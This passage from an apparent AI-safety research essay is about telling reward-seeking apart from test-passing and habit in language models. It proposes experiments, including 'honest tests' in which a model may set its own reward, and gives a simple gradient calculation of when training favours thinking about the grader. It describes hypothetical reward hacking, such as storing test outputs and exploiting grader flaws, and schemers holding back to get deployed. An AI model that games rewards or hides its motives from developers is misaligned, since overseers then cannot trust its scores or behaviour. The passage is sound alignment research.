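Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on what training might select for, shows that the first explanation covers several possible motives. A model might want high reward over a whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. It might want each single action to receive as much reinforcement as possible. Or it might want whatever gets it deployed, even if that means less reward. When a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, the first two motives lead to identical behaviour. The behaviour would differ under a scheme such as MONA, which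 can reward each action separately.

To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to make them recommend different actions. Three changes to the sorting task would do this.

| What the experimenter changes | Wants reward | Wants to pass the tests | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader now rewards an honest report of failure more than a pass | Reports failure | Still stores the outputs | Still stores the outputs |
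| A bug lets the model set its own training reward, but the tests will fail | Uses the bug | Writes a program that passes | Stores the outputs |
| The test file is missing, but an unfamiliar flaw would let any program pass | Uses the flaw | Uses the flaw | Tries to write a real program |

The changes work best together because the last one separates a habit from the two goals, and the other two separate the goals from each other. A model with mixed motives would give mixed results, and varying the size of the bonus for honesty or the difficulty of using the bug would then show how strong each motive is.

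Højmark and colleagues make a version of the first change by training copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader favours. A model acting only from habit would behave the same way under either belief, so a model whose behaviour changes with the belief is at least using its idea of the grader.

Redwood Research describes a version of the second change called an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated computer, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its reward in the current episode has little reason to hold back, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it. A schemer, or a model that wants to be deployed, would hold back to avoid that.

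The difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. A model may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train on the episode, in which case even a reward seeker would decline. Training a model to pass honest tests would make this worse, because it might learn only that such offers are tricks. Redwood Research therefore suggests that developers keep some high-quality checks out of training and use them only to look for cheating that the ordinary score missed. The essay estimates that developers would probably notice some misalignment in a reward seeker before it became dangerous, though they might not be able to tell which kind.

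### When training would favour thinking about the grader

Turner conceded in 2025 that a language model can already think about graders when it receives its first reward. Whether training then strengthens such thoughts depends on how they compete with the model's ordinary skill at the task. A small mathematical model shows which factors matter.

Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of its attempts a model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that. In the rest it relies on skills that belong to the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two kinds of attempt earn $R_g$ and $R_t$ on average. The expected reward is

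$$J=p\,R_g+(1-p)\,R_t$$

If training adjusts both the habit of thinking about the grader and the task skill by following the slope of $J$ at the same learning rate, then, on the usual S-shaped scale for probabilities, it pushes them with strengths of

$$p(1-p)(R_g-R_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,R_t(1-R_t)$$

Suppose $p$ starts at 1%, with $R_g=0.6$ and $R_t=0.4$. Thinking about the grader earns more reward, but the push towards it is only 0.00198. The push towards task skill is 0.2376, which is 120 times as strong. The model will probably get good at the task before it has thought about the grader often enough for the habit to spread. Once $R_t$ reaches 0.6, thinking about the grader no longer earns more reward.

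When a model trains on many different tasks, knowing how to please graders may help with all of them, while knowing how to sort a list helps only with sorting. If so, the pushes towards thinking about the grader add up across tasks, unlike the pushes towards separate skills. With 120 tasks, the two kinds of push start out equal. If the model at first thinks about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, it takes about 1,200 tasks for them to start out equal. In this calculation, reward-seeking depends on how varied the training is, how often the model thinks about graders before training, and how much that thinking raises its reward.

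The result depends on the assumption about transfer, which may be false. Skills unrelated to graders, such as arithmetic, also help with many tasks. Real attempts also don't divide neatly into two kinds. Task skill probably raises the reward of attempts that aim at the grader too, which would make reward-seeking easier to learn than calculated. Researchers could test this in small language models by setting the starting fraction and the number of tasks and seeing whether the habit spreads when the formula predicts.

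If it does, Herd's conclusion could be right for a reason he didn't give. He expects a more able planner to turn towards reward because its estimates are more accurate. In this calculation, ability matters during training, because a model that is better at guessing what graders want has a higher $R_g$ and so gets more reward for thinking about them.
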